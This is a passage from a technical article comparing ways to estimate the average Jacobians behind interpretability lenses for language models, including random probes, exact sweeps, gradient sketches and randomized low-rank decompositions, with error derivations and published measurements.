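| Orthogonal | d/k − 1 | 1,130% | 100% | 0% |

With few probes, the three choices are equally bad. Even 4,096 independent probes, which require as much compute as the exact matrix, leave an error as large as the matrix. Orthogonal probes reach zero error with the same number because they span the whole space.

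Random directions have no advantage over random rows. If one computes k rows of J chosen at random with replacement and scales them up by d/k, the variance formula for sampled matrix products in *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) gives (d − 1)/k. Choosing the rows without replacement gives d/k − 1.

The singular values of J don't appear in any of these laws. In the running example, 100 random vectors give the norm of J to within about 0.5% if the effective rank is 200, but the matrix they rebuild has an error 8.5 times that norm. Shrinking the estimate helps only a little, since the best multiple of the orthogonal estimate, PJ (the projection without the factor d/k), still has an error of 99.3% of the norm. Shrinking also leaves the lens readout unchanged, because the readout doesn't depend on scale.

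### Fresh probes on every prompt

A lens needs the average Jacobian over n prompts. If each prompt gets its own k probes, the probing errors are independent and average out along with the differences between prompts. If all the prompts had the same Jacobian, the squared relative error with Gaussian probes would be

$$\frac{d+1}{nk}.$$

For a hidden size of 4,096, with 32 new probes for each of 1,000 prompts, the squared relative error from probing alone is 4,097/32,000, or 0.128, which is a relative error of about 36%. Reusing the same 32 probes for every prompt would raise the relative error to 1,130%, because the errors would no longer average out across prompts.

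Real prompts have different Jacobians. Let σ be the typical distance of a per-prompt Jacobian from the true average, divided by the norm of that average. The mean squared norm of the per-prompt Jacobians is then 1 + σ² times the squared norm of the average, and the probing error grows with it. Adding the error from the choice of prompts gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat J - \bar J\|_F^2}{\|\bar J\|_F^2} = \frac{(d+1)(1+\sigma^2)}{nk} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

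### The same backward passes spent on exact rows

The comparison in this part is a derivation from these error laws, not a measurement on a model. The random-probe estimate uses B = nk backward passes. With the same B passes, the exact sweep covers B/d prompts, and its squared relative error is σ²d/B. The random-probe error exceeds this by

- (d + 1 + σ²(k + 1))/B for Gaussian probes,
- (d − 1 + σ²(k − 1))/B for random signs, and
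- (d − k)/B for orthogonal probes.

All three are positive until the number of orthogonal probes reaches d, where the two methods coincide. The exact sweep on fewer prompts therefore has the lower expected error, no matter how much the prompts differ.

In the worked case, 32,000 passes pay for an exact sweep of 7.8 prompts. Rounding up to eight takes 2% more passes.

| Scatter between prompts, σ | Exact sweep, 7.8 prompts | 32 Gaussian probes on each of 1,000 prompts |
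|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 36% |
| 0.57 | 20% | 41% |
| 1 | 36% | 51% |
| 2 | 72% | 80% |

The value 2 is the rough estimate for the DeepSeek Coder lens. The value 0.57 comes from *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, which covers a model with a hidden size of 4,096. Two lenses for the same version of that model, fitted on separate sets of 25 prompts, had a cosine of 0.987 at layer 20. If their errors are independent, each lens has an error of about 11%, and multiplying by √25 gives σ ≈ 0.57. At that σ, the exact sweep has half the error of the random probes. When prompts differ a lot, the two methods have nearly equal errors, because most of the error in both comes from the choice of prompts.

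The derivation assumes that the prompts are independent draws of equal length, that the probes are independent of the prompts, and that every backward pass takes the same amount of compute. It leaves out the forward passes, 1,000 for the random method and eight for the exact sweep, which would add about 3% to the random method's compute and almost nothing to the sweep's. The comparison also counts errors in all directions equally, although a readout may depend on only a few of those directions.

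In the running example, 32 probes on each of 1,000 prompts would take 23 hours on one machine. The error would be 47% even if all the prompts shared one Jacobian. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 717,000 passes, or 22 days, the same time as an exact sweep of 100 prompts.

A researcher can draw on the variety of 1,000 texts without random vectors by rotating through sets of 32 coordinates, one set per text, and averaging each row of the lens over the seven or eight texts that covered it. The expected error is the same as for the exact sweep with the same number of backward passes.

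Part of the problem is averaging the outer products. If all the prompts had the same Jacobian, solving linear equations would recover it exactly from any 4,096 independent probes. In *On Blackbox Backpropagation and Jacobian Sensing* (2017), Choromanski and Sindhwani use known sparsity or symmetry to recover a Jacobian from a small number of random perturbations.

The comparison is different for the average of $J^\top J$ over many inputs, which describes how strongly a network responds to each input direction. Each backward pass from a Gaussian probe u gives a vector $v = J^\top u$, and $vv^\top$ is an unbiased estimate of $J^\top J$. *RB-LDC* (2026) proves this and suggests checking the accuracy by comparing estimates from separate sets of probes. For one fixed Jacobian, the squared relative error with k probes is (r + 1)/k, where r is the effective rank. This formula doesn't include the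 hidden size, so a few probes on each of many inputs can estimate the average more accurately than exact Jacobians on a few inputs. *Q-WAM* uses 12 probes on each of 10,919 frames of robot data, about 131,000 in all, for activations with around 1,000 coordinates. Exact Jacobians would have taken 37 times as many passes per frame, and differences between frames would have mostly masked the added precision.

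### Which public lenses use random probes

The worked case matches a lens available for download on Hugging Face, where the user Kameshr offers lenses for Llama 3.1 8B (hidden size 4,096) and Qwen2.5 7B (hidden size 3,584). The documentation lists 1,000 prompts and 32 projections for each model and calls the method a "fused Hutchinson VJP estimator". It doesn't state whether the projections are Gaussian, random signs or orthogonal, or whether each prompt gets new ones, and it gives no accuracy figures.

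With 32 probes, the probe distribution hardly matters, but it does matter whether prompts share the same probes. If each prompt has its own probes and the method is the outer-product average, the law gives a probing error of at least 36% for Llama and 33% for Qwen, and more to the extent that prompts differ. If all the prompts share the same 32 probes, the matrices have rank 32 at most, so finding a higher rank in the downloaded files would rule this out. One can also test accuracy directly with little compute, by calculating a few J-lens vectors exactly and comparing them with the same vectors from the downloaded matrix. Each exact vector takes one backward pass per prompt.

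Most other public lenses come from exact sweeps. solarkyle used Anthropic's reference code, as did Neuronpedia for *jacobian lens*, a collection of lenses for open models. The example code on another page, also titled *jacobian lens*, uses the number 32 too, but as the number of exact coordinates in each batch.

*JLence*, an independent reproduction, also runs d exact backward passes. In its author's checks, products of the matrix with a vector agreed with finite differences to within 0.5% to 2.1%. Computing the matrices at all layers of Qwen2.5 7B took about 13 minutes on an Apple M3 Max laptop, using a small sample of text. The exact sweep is therefore practical at this size, and Kameshr's 32,000 passes would have been enough for exact sweeps on nearly nine prompts.

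Random probes are well suited to comparing Jacobians, and the Olmo lenses use them to compare 24 stages of training. Each stage's Jacobian is multiplied by the same 32 normalized Gaussian vectors, and the files hold the 32 products but no rebuilt matrix. Because the vectors don't change, differences between the products come from the model and the choice of prompts.

### Subtracting what is already known

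The error of the outer-product estimator is proportional to the norm of the matrix it estimates, so removing a known part A first makes it smaller. The revised estimator is

$$\hat J = A + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i c_i^\top (J - A).$$

This takes no additional passes, because $c^\top A$ needs only a multiplication by a known matrix. The squared error becomes proportional to $\|J-A\|_F^2$.

The obvious candidate for A is the identity matrix, which the residual connection contributes. Under the usual convention of summing over target positions, this contribution is exactly the identity. Averaging over all pairs of positions in a text of S tokens instead gives the identity times 2/(S + 1), because only S of the S(S + 1)/2 pairs match a position with itself. At 128 tokens, this factor is 0.016, so subtracting the full identity would make the error much larger.

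The Olmo measurements show how much the identity can dominate. The raw products for a randomly initialized model and the fully trained one had a cosine of 0.509. Subtracting the probe from each product, which is equivalent to subtracting the identity from J, reduced the cosine to 0.008. The raw cosine would therefore have understated how much training changed the matrix.

These two numbers also give a rough estimate of the gain in accuracy. If the non-identity parts of the two Jacobians are unrelated to each other and to the identity, and the trained Jacobian differs from the identity at least as much as the untrained one does, then the identity accounts for between 26% and 51% of the trained Jacobian's squared norm. Subtracting it would lower the probing error in the worked case from 36% to between 25% and 31%.

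The gain varies with depth. At the target layer, J is the identity and the error disappears, while in early layers the identity is usually a small part of the matrix. The gain also varies between models. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis on LessWrong, found that the strongest directions in GPT-2 medium's lens matrices are amplified about ten times as much as the plain residual path, and such directions account for much of the squared norm.

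The subtracted matrix A can also be, for example, a lens from an earlier training checkpoint or an exact lens from a few prompts. But subtracting the same matrix from every prompt's Jacobian does not change how much the Jacobians vary between prompts. Even if A were the true average, random probes would at best match the error of the exact sweep for the same number of passes.

### Sketches that save storage

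The methods so far aim to avoid backward passes. In other applications, the passes are practical to run but their results are too large to keep. The gradient of a loss with respect to 100 million parameters takes one backward pass to compute and 400 MB to store at four bytes per number, so the gradients for a million training examples would take 400 TB.

The standard remedy relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. *FLASHSKETCH* (Dwaraknath, Kim and Pilanci, 2026) states that, for any n points and any ε between 0 and 1, a random projection to a number of dimensions proportional to $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ preserves all pairwise distances to within a factor of 1 ± ε, with high probability. The simplest projection multiplies each vector by a k-row matrix S of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/k.

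The original dimension doesn't enter the bound. For a million vectors and a tolerance of 10% on squared distances, a standard tail bound for Gaussian projections gives k of about 12,000, whether the vectors have 100 million entries or 100 billion. Dot products survive as well. For two vectors x and y, the dot product of Sx and Sy has mean x·y and variance

$$\frac{\|x\|^2\|y\|^2 + (x\cdot y)^2}{k}.$$

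At k = 8,192, the typical error is between 1.1% and 1.6% of the product of the two lengths.

The outer-product estimator also computes a sketch of this kind, then maps it back to an estimate of J. If the scaled probes are the rows of S, the k backward passes give SJ, and the estimate of J is $S^\top S J$. The inner product of two columns of J can be estimated from SJ with an error of order $1/\sqrt{k}$ times the product of their lengths, but the rebuilt J has a relative error of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

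#### Attributing outputs to training data

Training-data attribution looks for the training examples that most influenced a model's behavior on a query. A simple score for each example is the dot product of its gradient with the query's gradient. A sketch of each training gradient can be stored once and compared with the sketch of every new query's gradient.

Schioppa (2024), in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, compared sketching the full gradient with the common shortcut of keeping the gradient for only one layer, using GPT-2 and 4,096 pairs of texts. Attribution scores from a single layer had a correlation of at most 0.90 with scores from the full gradient, and only 0.16 when that layer was the token embeddings. Scores from a sketch of 8,192 numbers had a correlation of 0.98.

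A dense projection matrix of that size would take up more than 3 TB for 100 million parameters. Schioppa's AFJL sketch avoids storing one. It flips the signs of the entries at random, mixes all the entries with a fast fixed transform, multiplies each by a random number and keeps the first k. Older fast sketches instead pick entries from random places in memory, which is slow on Google's TPU chips. The table shows the number of dimensions each sketch needed to reach a correlation of 0.95, and the time and peak memory it took to sketch one GPT-2 gradient.

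| Sketch | Dimensions needed | Time on a V100 GPU | Time on a TPU v2 | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FJL (older) | 1,024 | 123 ms | 8,997 ms | 6.9 GB |
| AFFD | 1,024 | 205 ms | 134 ms | 3.2 GB |
| AFJL | 4,096 | 116 ms | 89 ms | 2.9 GB |
| QK | 16,384 | 82 ms | 64 ms | 1.7 GB |

The faster sketches need more dimensions for the same quality. Raising the correlation to 0.99 took eight times as many dimensions in every case.

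*Under the Influence* (2026) avoids the large projection matrix in another way. It keeps the gradient of each weight matrix in matrix form and sketches it by multiplying it by a small random matrix on each side. Reducing a 4,096 × 4,096 gradient to 64 × 64 this way takes two random matrices with about 524,000 entries in total, compared with 69 billion for a dense projection to the same output size.

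A high correlation does not guarantee the right top result. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) studies TRAK, an attribution method that includes a random projection. The most positively influential training example matched exactly in 68% of cases with 1,350 dimensions, 44% with 900 and 26% with 450. One would expect this when the leading candidates have similar scores, because a small error can then swap them.

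#### Faster kernels

Sparse sketches reduce the arithmetic by adding each input entry, with a random sign, to only a few output entries. Because the destinations are random, many GPU threads write to the same places in slow main memory and have to wait for one another. Dwaraknath and colleagues divide the input and output into blocks and compute each output block from only a few input blocks. One group of threads can then add up a whole output block in fast local memory and write it to main memory once. Using more input blocks improves the mixing but takes more time.

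On an RTX 4090, the kernel was on average 1.73 times as fast as the next best method across the numerical benchmarks. For approximating products of the form $A^\top A$, it was 7.6 times as fast as a dense Gaussian projection. In an attribution pipeline for a small digit classifier, it made the projection step up to 3.2 times as fast without loss of quality. These speedups apply only to the projection, and each training example still needs its own backward pass.

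Sketches are linear, so the sketch of a sum is the sum of the sketches. *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) uses this to compress a Jacobian without storing the whole matrix in memory. The method computes the Jacobian in batches, shrinks the columns and then the rows of each batch, and adds up the results.

#### Sketched Lanczos

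Sketches can also hold directions that are too long to store in full. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, estimate how uncertain a trained network is about a new input. Let J(x) be the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the p parameters, and let the columns of U be the k parameter directions to which the network's outputs on its training data are most sensitive. The score is

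$$\|J(x)\|_F^2 - \|J(x)U\|_F^2.$$

It is high when the output depends on directions that the training data left unconstrained.

The Lanczos algorithm finds these directions one at a time from matrix-vector products, but storing k of them for a network with p parameters takes kp numbers. Miani and colleagues sketch each direction down to s numbers as soon as the algorithm produces it, then orthogonalize the sketches. They prove that this gives nearly the same score as orthogonalizing first and then sketching. For t outputs, the error is roughly $\sqrt{kt/s}$ and depends only logarithmically on p.

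The experiments compared methods that could store at most 3p numbers, enough for three unsketched directions. The measure was AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a familiar one; guessing gives 0.5. The sketched method's advantage was clearest where memory was the constraint. On an image transformer with 200 million parameters, it had the highest AUROC of the methods tested on seven of eight held-out classes, ranging from 0.56 to 0.83 across those seven, though this result comes from a single trained model. On a digit classifier with 15,000 parameters, its AUROC was 0.26 on images of clothing, while an ensemble of separately trained networks reached 0.94.

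### Randomizing products inside the backward pass

The outer-product estimator adds randomness at the output and then runs an exact backward pass. Bakong, Massoulié and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Approximate Vector-Jacobian Products for Efficient Backpropagation*, randomize the backward pass to reduce the computation it requires. Before multiplying a layer's incoming gradient g by the transposed local Jacobian, their method multiplies g by a random matrix R whose mean is the identity. In the simplest version, R keeps entry i of g with probability $p_i$ and divides it by $p_i$, and otherwise sets it to zero, so the layer processes only the entries that were kept.

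If each local product is unbiased given the noise from later layers, the final gradient is unbiased too. Its variance comes from the new noise at each layer and the noise arriving from later layers. A layer damps the incoming noise if it shrinks vectors and can amplify it if it stretches them.

Bakong and colleagues also derive the best unbiased estimate of rank at most r for a known matrix. It keeps r of the matrix's singular directions at random and divides each by $p_i$, the probability of keeping it. The best probabilities minimize $\sum_i \sigma_i^2/p_i$, where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values and the $p_i$ add up to r. They are proportional to the singular values unless that would make a probability exceed 1. *Unbiased Low-Rank Approximation for Repeated Matrix-Vector Multiplication* (2026) traces the construction to a 2019 paper by Benzing and colleagues.

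For the earlier matrix with singular values 10 and 5, and r = 1, the optimal scheme keeps the first singular direction with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. In either case, it changes the singular value to 15. The relative error is 89%, compared with 100% for one random-sign probe. Always keeping the direction with the larger singular value gives 45%, but that estimate is biased. The optimal scheme requires the singular directions in advance, which are available for a layer's weight matrix but not for the end-to-end Jacobian used in a lens.

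Bakong and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits, and a convolutional network and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They didn't test language models. In the two larger networks, the method replaced the products at every linear layer except the last, keeping between 5% and 50% of the directions or entries. Accuracy fell only slightly in many settings, and choosing the probabilities from the data worked better than using the same probability everywhere. The scheme that is optimal for each layer alone didn't consistently perform best, which they attribute to it ignoring later steps of the pass.

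An older paper, *Memory Efficient Backpropagation through Large Linear Layers*, saves memory by storing a sketch of each layer's inputs. The method approximates the weight gradients, which a lens doesn't use.

According to Bakong and colleagues, a pass that uses less compute is worthwhile in training only if the compute per step falls by a larger factor than the total variance rises. The same test applies to a lens. If σ is 2, as estimated for DeepSeek Coder, an exact pass over one prompt has a squared relative error of 4 from the choice of prompt. Halving the compute per pass is then worthwhile only if the randomness adds less than another 4. Suppose that each of the running example's 92 layers adds the same relative amount of independent noise, and that no layer damps or amplifies it. The noise added at each layer would then have to stay below about 0.6% of the squared length of the vector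 passing through.

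## Low-rank approximation of the Jacobian

The outer-product estimator has the same error whatever the singular values of J. If a few singular values dominate, it is much better to use the same passes to find the directions that J stretches most and approximate J only along those. A rank-r approximation consists of r input directions, r output directions and r stretching factors, and can be computed with slightly more than 2r matrix-vector products. Its accuracy is limited by the size of the singular values it leaves out.

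### The randomized singular value decomposition

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of V are the perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values. Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, describe a way to approximate it from matrix-vector products alone. For a target rank r and p extra probes, the steps are:

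1. Draw r + p Gaussian probes and make them the columns of a matrix Ω.
2. Compute Y = JΩ, which takes one JVP per probe.
3. Find perpendicular unit vectors with the same span as the columns of Y, and make them the columns of a matrix Q.
4. Compute $B = Q^\top J$, which takes one VJP per column of Q.
5. Compute the SVD of B, which has only r + p rows. Multiplying its output directions by Q gives those of J.

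The resulting approximation is $QQ^\top J$. Each column of $Y$ is a random combination of $J$'s left singular vectors, weighted by the singular values, so the span of $Q$ tends to align with the dominant ones. Step 4 computes the part of $J$'s output inside that span exactly, so the only error is the part outside it.

The Jacobian with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3) has singular values 10 and 5, with output directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The single probe (1, 1) gives (14, −1), which lies almost along the dominant output direction. Projecting the Jacobian onto (14, −1) gives a rank-one approximation with a relative error of 45.1% in the Frobenius norm, compared with 44.7% for the best possible rank-one approximation. The probe (1, −1) instead gives (−2, −7), which is closer to the weaker direction, and the error is 87%.

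Extra probes, or oversampling, are the standard protection against such bad luck. For Gaussian probes and p ≥ 2, Halko and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\|J - QQ^\top J\|_F \le \sqrt{1 + \frac{r}{p-1}}\;\Big(\sum_{j>r}\sigma_j^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The sum runs over the discarded singular values, and its square root is the error of the best rank-r approximation. Halko and colleagues recommend p = 5 or 10 for ordinary use and p = r when the error must be near the optimum. Setting p = r reduces the first factor to about 1.4. The algorithm depends only on the total number of probes, so the bound holds for every way of dividing that total into r and p, and we can use the tightest resulting bound.

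The other protection is power iteration, which replaces JΩ in step 2 with $(JJ^\top)^q J\Omega$ for a small whole number q. The matrix $(JJ^\top)^q J$ has the same output directions as J, but each singular value σ becomes $\sigma^{2q+1}$, so the weak directions interfere less. In the example, one round reduces the unlucky probe's error from 87% to 68%, and a second reduces it to 48%. Each round takes another VJP and another JVP per probe. The software must also re-orthogonalize the vectors between products, or rounding error wipes out the weaker directions.

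Power iteration helps most with the spectral norm of the error, which is the largest factor by which the difference between J and its approximation stretches any vector. At hidden size 7,168, with r = 64 and p = 10, Halko and colleagues' bound on this norm is about 200 times the 65th singular value without power iteration. One round lowers the bound to 5.9 times that value, and two rounds lower it to 2.9 times. They have no equivalent theorem for the Frobenius norm. Power iteration cannot make the error smaller, in either norm, than that of the best approximation of the same rank.

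### A fast and a slow spectrum

The table compares two matrices of size 7,168, one whose jth singular value is 1/j and one whose jth singular value is $1/\sqrt{j}$. For each rank, it shows the relative error of the best approximation of that rank and the tightest bound on the expected error when the randomized SVD uses ten more probes than the rank.

| | Fast spectrum, 1/j | Slow spectrum, 1/√j |
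|---|---|---|
| Best rank-64 copy | 9.7% | 71% |
| Randomized SVD, 74 probes | at most 18% | at most 89% |
| Best rank-512 copy | 3.3% | 53% |
| Randomized SVD, 522 probes | at most 6.7% | at most 75% |

With 74 probes, the method takes 148 passes. The outer-product estimator with 148 orthogonal probes would have an error of 690% on either matrix. But no method can compress the matrix with the slow spectrum much, because an error of 10% requires about 6,500 directions, nearly as many as the full matrix has. The matrix with the fast spectrum requires 60.

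### The same probes on every prompt

For a lens, the target is the average Jacobian $\bar J$ over n prompts. Matrix products are linear, so

$$\bar J\,\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n J_i\,\Omega, \qquad Q^\top \bar J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n Q^\top J_i.$$

The per-prompt sketches sum to a sketch of the summed Jacobian only if every prompt uses the same Ω and, later, the same Q. Fresh probes on each prompt suit the outer-product estimator, but here they would make the summed sketch lean toward directions in which individual Jacobians are strong, even if their effects cancel in the average.

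Q depends on the sum over all the prompts, so the backward passes can't start until the forward sweep has covered the last prompt. The computation processes every prompt twice, and each round of power iteration adds two more passes over the prompts. The results must be averaged over prompts after every product. Applying $J_i^\top J_i$ within each prompt and averaging only at the end would find the leading directions of the average of $J_i^\top J_i$, which generally differ from those of the average Jacobian.

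The table gives the cost for one layer of the running example, at 2.6 seconds per pass in either mode.

| Copy of one layer's matrix | Passes per prompt | Time per prompt | Time for 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 64, 74 probes | 148 | 6.4 minutes | 4.5 days |
| Rank 64, one round of power iteration | 296 | 13 minutes | 8.9 days |
| Rank 512, 522 probes | 1,044 | 45 minutes | 31 days |
| Exact | 7,168 | 5.25 hours | 219 days |

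The low-rank times are probably underestimates. If a JVP took two and a half times as long as a VJP, as it did on the image generator FLUX.1-schnell, they would rise by 75%.

Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the spectrum. Suppose we have one machine for 2.2 days, and prompts vary as widely as they seemed to in the DeepSeek Coder fit. An exact sweep covers ten prompts and has an error of about 63%. The rank-64 method covers 484 prompts, which reduces the error from the choice of prompts to 9%. Its total error would be roughly 20% with the fast spectrum, but at least 71% with the slow spectrum, in which case the exact sweep would be better.

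The comparison changes again if one wants every layer, because the method in the last row of the table computes all 92 matrices at once. The best low-rank strategy for many layers starts with backward passes from 74 random output vectors, which sketch the input directions of all 92 matrices together. But those directions differ from layer to layer, so each layer then needs its own 74 JVPs. A JVP crosses half the network on average, so the total is about 3,500 full-depth passes per prompt, half the compute of the exact sweep. For rank 512 the total is 24,500 passes, more than three times the compute of the exact sweep. The break-even point is about 150 probes for all layers, compared with 3,584 for a single layer.

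### Why both modes are needed

JVPs alone can't recover a low-rank Jacobian efficiently, even in the rank-one case $J = \sigma u w^\top$, where $u$ is the output direction and $w$ the input direction. A JVP returns $Jv = \sigma (w \cdot v)\,u$. The first product reveals $u$, but each further one gives only the dot product of $w$ with the next probe, so determining $w$ takes $d$ products however the probes are chosen. A single VJP with $u$ returns all of $\sigma w$.

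The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

both have rank one, and both send (1, 1) to (14, 0). The same count applies at rank r. The output directions take r JVPs, after which each JVP supplies r of the rd numbers on the input side, so the total is still d.

Recovering J from JVPs alone or VJPs alone requires extra knowledge about J. If J is symmetric, JVPs and VJPs are the same, so either kind is enough. If J's input directions are known to lie in a given m-dimensional subspace, m JVPs along a basis of that subspace determine J. Some applications need only one side of J. For example, backward passes are enough to find the input directions that later layers respond to.

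Software that lacks fast JVPs can use finite differences or two backward passes instead. Finite differences do less harm here than in a direct readout, because their errors perturb the basis Q but the exact VJPs in step 4 still give the correct projection of J onto the span of Q.

### One visit per prompt with generalized Nyström

Nyström's method, which is much older, approximates positive semidefinite matrices from products on one side. Nakatsukasa (2020), in *Fast and stable randomized low-rank matrix approximation*, studies a version for general matrices called generalized Nyström. It draws both sets of probes in advance, r input probes as the columns of X and r + s output probes as the columns of Z, and combines the products as

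$$J \approx JX\,\big(Z^\top J X\big)^{+}\, Z^\top J.$$

The superscript + denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when the matrix is square and invertible and gives the least-squares solution otherwise. The recommended s is half of r.

*Faster Linear Algebra Algorithms with Structured Random Matrices* (2025) derives this formula as a shortcut for the randomized SVD. Both methods approximate J by combining Q's columns, using least squares to fit the coefficients. The randomized SVD solves the least-squares problem exactly, which requires $Q^\top J$. Generalized Nyström measures the error only along the random directions in Z, so it doesn't need $Q^\top J$.

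The two-by-two example shows the price. With x = (1, 1) and z = (1, 1), the products are Jx = (14, −1), $z^\top J$ = (2, 11) and $z^\top J x$ = 13. The resulting copy reproduces both products exactly, but its relative error is 69%, where the randomized SVD with the same x has 45%. In general, with Gaussian probes, the typical error exceeds that of the randomized SVD by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{r}{s-1}},$$

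which is about 1.75 for r = 74 and s = 37. This follows from the same calculation as the bound of Halko and colleagues, and Nakatsukasa prints a slightly looser factor of about 2. The passes per prompt rise from 148 to 185.

In return, each prompt needs only one visit. Because the sketches are additive, several machines can process different prompts and add their sketches at the end. A researcher can also add or remove prompts later without reprocessing the others, which is convenient for a lens that grows from ten prompts to a thousand. The randomized SVD would need a new Q and new backward passes on the old prompts each time the set of prompts changed.

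Nakatsukasa also measured speed-ups of up to ten times over the randomized SVD, on a matrix with 50,000 rows and at ranks up to 10,000. The speed-ups come from not orthogonalizing the columns of Y. This advantage doesn't carry over to Jacobians, where orthogonalization takes a negligible share of the time because every product requires a pass through the whole model.

The small matrix $Z^\top J X$ is usually close to singular, so inverting it can magnify rounding errors. Nakatsukasa's stabilized version ignores that matrix's singular values below a threshold set by the rounding error, and he proves that this keeps the result accurate. His tests used 64-bit arithmetic, where the threshold is tiny. Passes in a 16-bit format would need a threshold many orders of magnitude higher, and the approximation would lose its directions with smaller singular values.

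### Are transformer Jacobians low-rank?

Published measurements seem to disagree.

In the GPT-2 medium fit, capturing 90% of the spectral variance (the sum of the squared singular values) took between 562 and 858 of the 1,024 directions, depending on the layer. An approximation with that many directions still has a relative error of 32%, the square root of the missing 10%. If all the singular values were equal, capturing 90% would take 922 directions, so by this measure the singular values of this model's lens matrices are not far from equal.

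In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) computed the average Jacobian from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to its last block, over 1,000 prompts of up to 64 tokens. They report that its singular values fall rapidly and that a small number of directions carry most of the effect on the output. They used the matrix to filter activations before training a sparse autoencoder, a network that extracts sparse features. Although few directions dominated, they used 1,536 of the 2,304, or two thirds, after also trying 768, 1,152 and 1,792. This filtering made it easier to read concepts from the activations on the benchmark SAEBench. They warn that the discarded directions are only weaker on average and may still carry meaning.

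Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* finds that a language model's "detached" Jacobians can be almost rank one. To compute them, Golden freezes the nonlinear factors of each operation, such as attention weights and normalization, at their values for one text, then differentiates what remains with respect to each input token's embedding. Multiplying these matrices by the token embeddings and adding the results reproduces the model's output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, which the ordinary Jacobian doesn't do. Golden measures how close the matrices are to rank one by their stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the largest squared singular value. Over 100 short phrases, the stable rank for the first token averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. At those values, a rank-one approximation has a relative error of 10% and 24%, respectively.

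Gurnee and colleagues, finally, report a low-rank subspace in the early layers of Anthropic's models.

| Model | Matrix | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | average over prompts, several layers | 562 to 858 of 1,024 directions for 90% of squared norm |
| Gemma-2-2B | average over prompts, layer 12 of 26 | rapid fall, but 1,536 of 2,304 directions kept |
| Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | one text, embedding to output, nonlinear factors frozen | stable rank 1.01 and 1.06 at the first token |
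| Anthropic's models | average over prompts, early layers | low-rank subspace |

Much of the disagreement could come from the choice of measure alone. Consider a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix that stretches 36 directions by a factor of 10 and leaves lengths in the other 988 unchanged. Its stable rank is 46 and its effective rank is 58, but capturing 90% of its squared norm takes 566 directions. The 36 strong directions account for 78% of the squared norm, and the next 12% is spread equally over hundreds of weak ones. With 6 strong directions instead of 36, the count rises to 863. These two counts are close to the ends of the range measured in GPT-2 medium, where the strongest directions also have about ten times the gain of the residual path. The measured counts are therefore compatible with a few dozen dominant directions added to an identity matrix, but they don't prove that the matrices have this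 structure.

How well a low-rank approximation works also depends on the layer. At the target layer, the Jacobian is the identity and has full rank. Golden found that the dimensionality of the cumulative map from the embeddings falls steadily as it includes more layers. A map from an early layer to the end crosses most of the network, so it should be more concentrated than a map from a late layer, consistent with the finding of Gurnee and colleagues.

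Token position probably explains the most extreme numbers. Golden's near-rank-one matrices come from the first token of each text and also have the largest singular values, whereas lens fits usually skip the opening tokens.

Averaging the Jacobian over prompts can lower or raise its rank. It can lower the rank by removing directions whose effects cancel, and raise it by mixing matrices whose strong directions differ. An average over too few prompts also contains sampling noise, which is likely to spread over many directions and so make the lens look closer to full rank than the true average is.

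None of these measurements covers a model near the size of the running example. If the proportions measured in GPT-2 medium held at hidden size 7,168, reaching a 32% error would take between 3,900 and 6,000 directions. The randomized SVD would then need more passes than the exact sweep, even for a single layer.

After a small sketch, one can check the low-rank approximation before committing to it by drawing a few new Gaussian probes ω and computing the part of each Jω outside the span of Q. The average squared length of these residuals is an unbiased estimate of the approximation's squared error, and each probe takes only one JVP. For a Jacobian averaged over prompts, these probes must also be the same on every prompt. Halko and colleagues suggest starting with a sketch of, say, 32 probes and doubling the number until the error is small enough, reusing the earlier products at each stage.

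For large cases, Golden used Lanczos iteration, which builds up the leading singular vectors one after another, and found the top 16 for texts of up to 100 tokens on Gemma 3 4B. Lanczos methods are sometimes more accurate than the randomized SVD for the same number of products. But each step depends on the one before, so the products can't run as one batch, and for an average over prompts, every step would take a forward and a backward sweep over all the prompts. Lanczos is therefore better suited to single texts than to averages.

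A low-rank approximation with a small error may still lose the content a researcher is interested in, because truncation keeps the dominant singular directions first. In Golden's examples, the leading singular vector mostly decodes into common words and punctuation that could grammatically come next, and more specific concepts tend to appear in later vectors. The dominant directions of the GPT-2 medium lens also favored grammar and punctuation over content.

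### Sketches in use

The best-documented example comes from computer vision. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) uses DINOv2-S, an image model trained without human judgments, to measure how different two images look to people. The model's early layers keep the spatial detail of an image, but many of their 384 feature directions hardly affect the output. The method therefore estimates the average of $J^\top J$, where $J$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the features of one image patch after the first block, and keeps the 64 leading directions.

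The fit uses the same backward-pass estimator of $J^\top J$ as *RB-LDC*, with four crops from each of 100 images and eight Gaussian probes per crop. It takes 3,200 backward passes, 48 times fewer than exact Jacobians would need, and runs in 35 seconds on one A100. Unlike a sketch of the average Jacobian, this estimate can use new probes for each crop.

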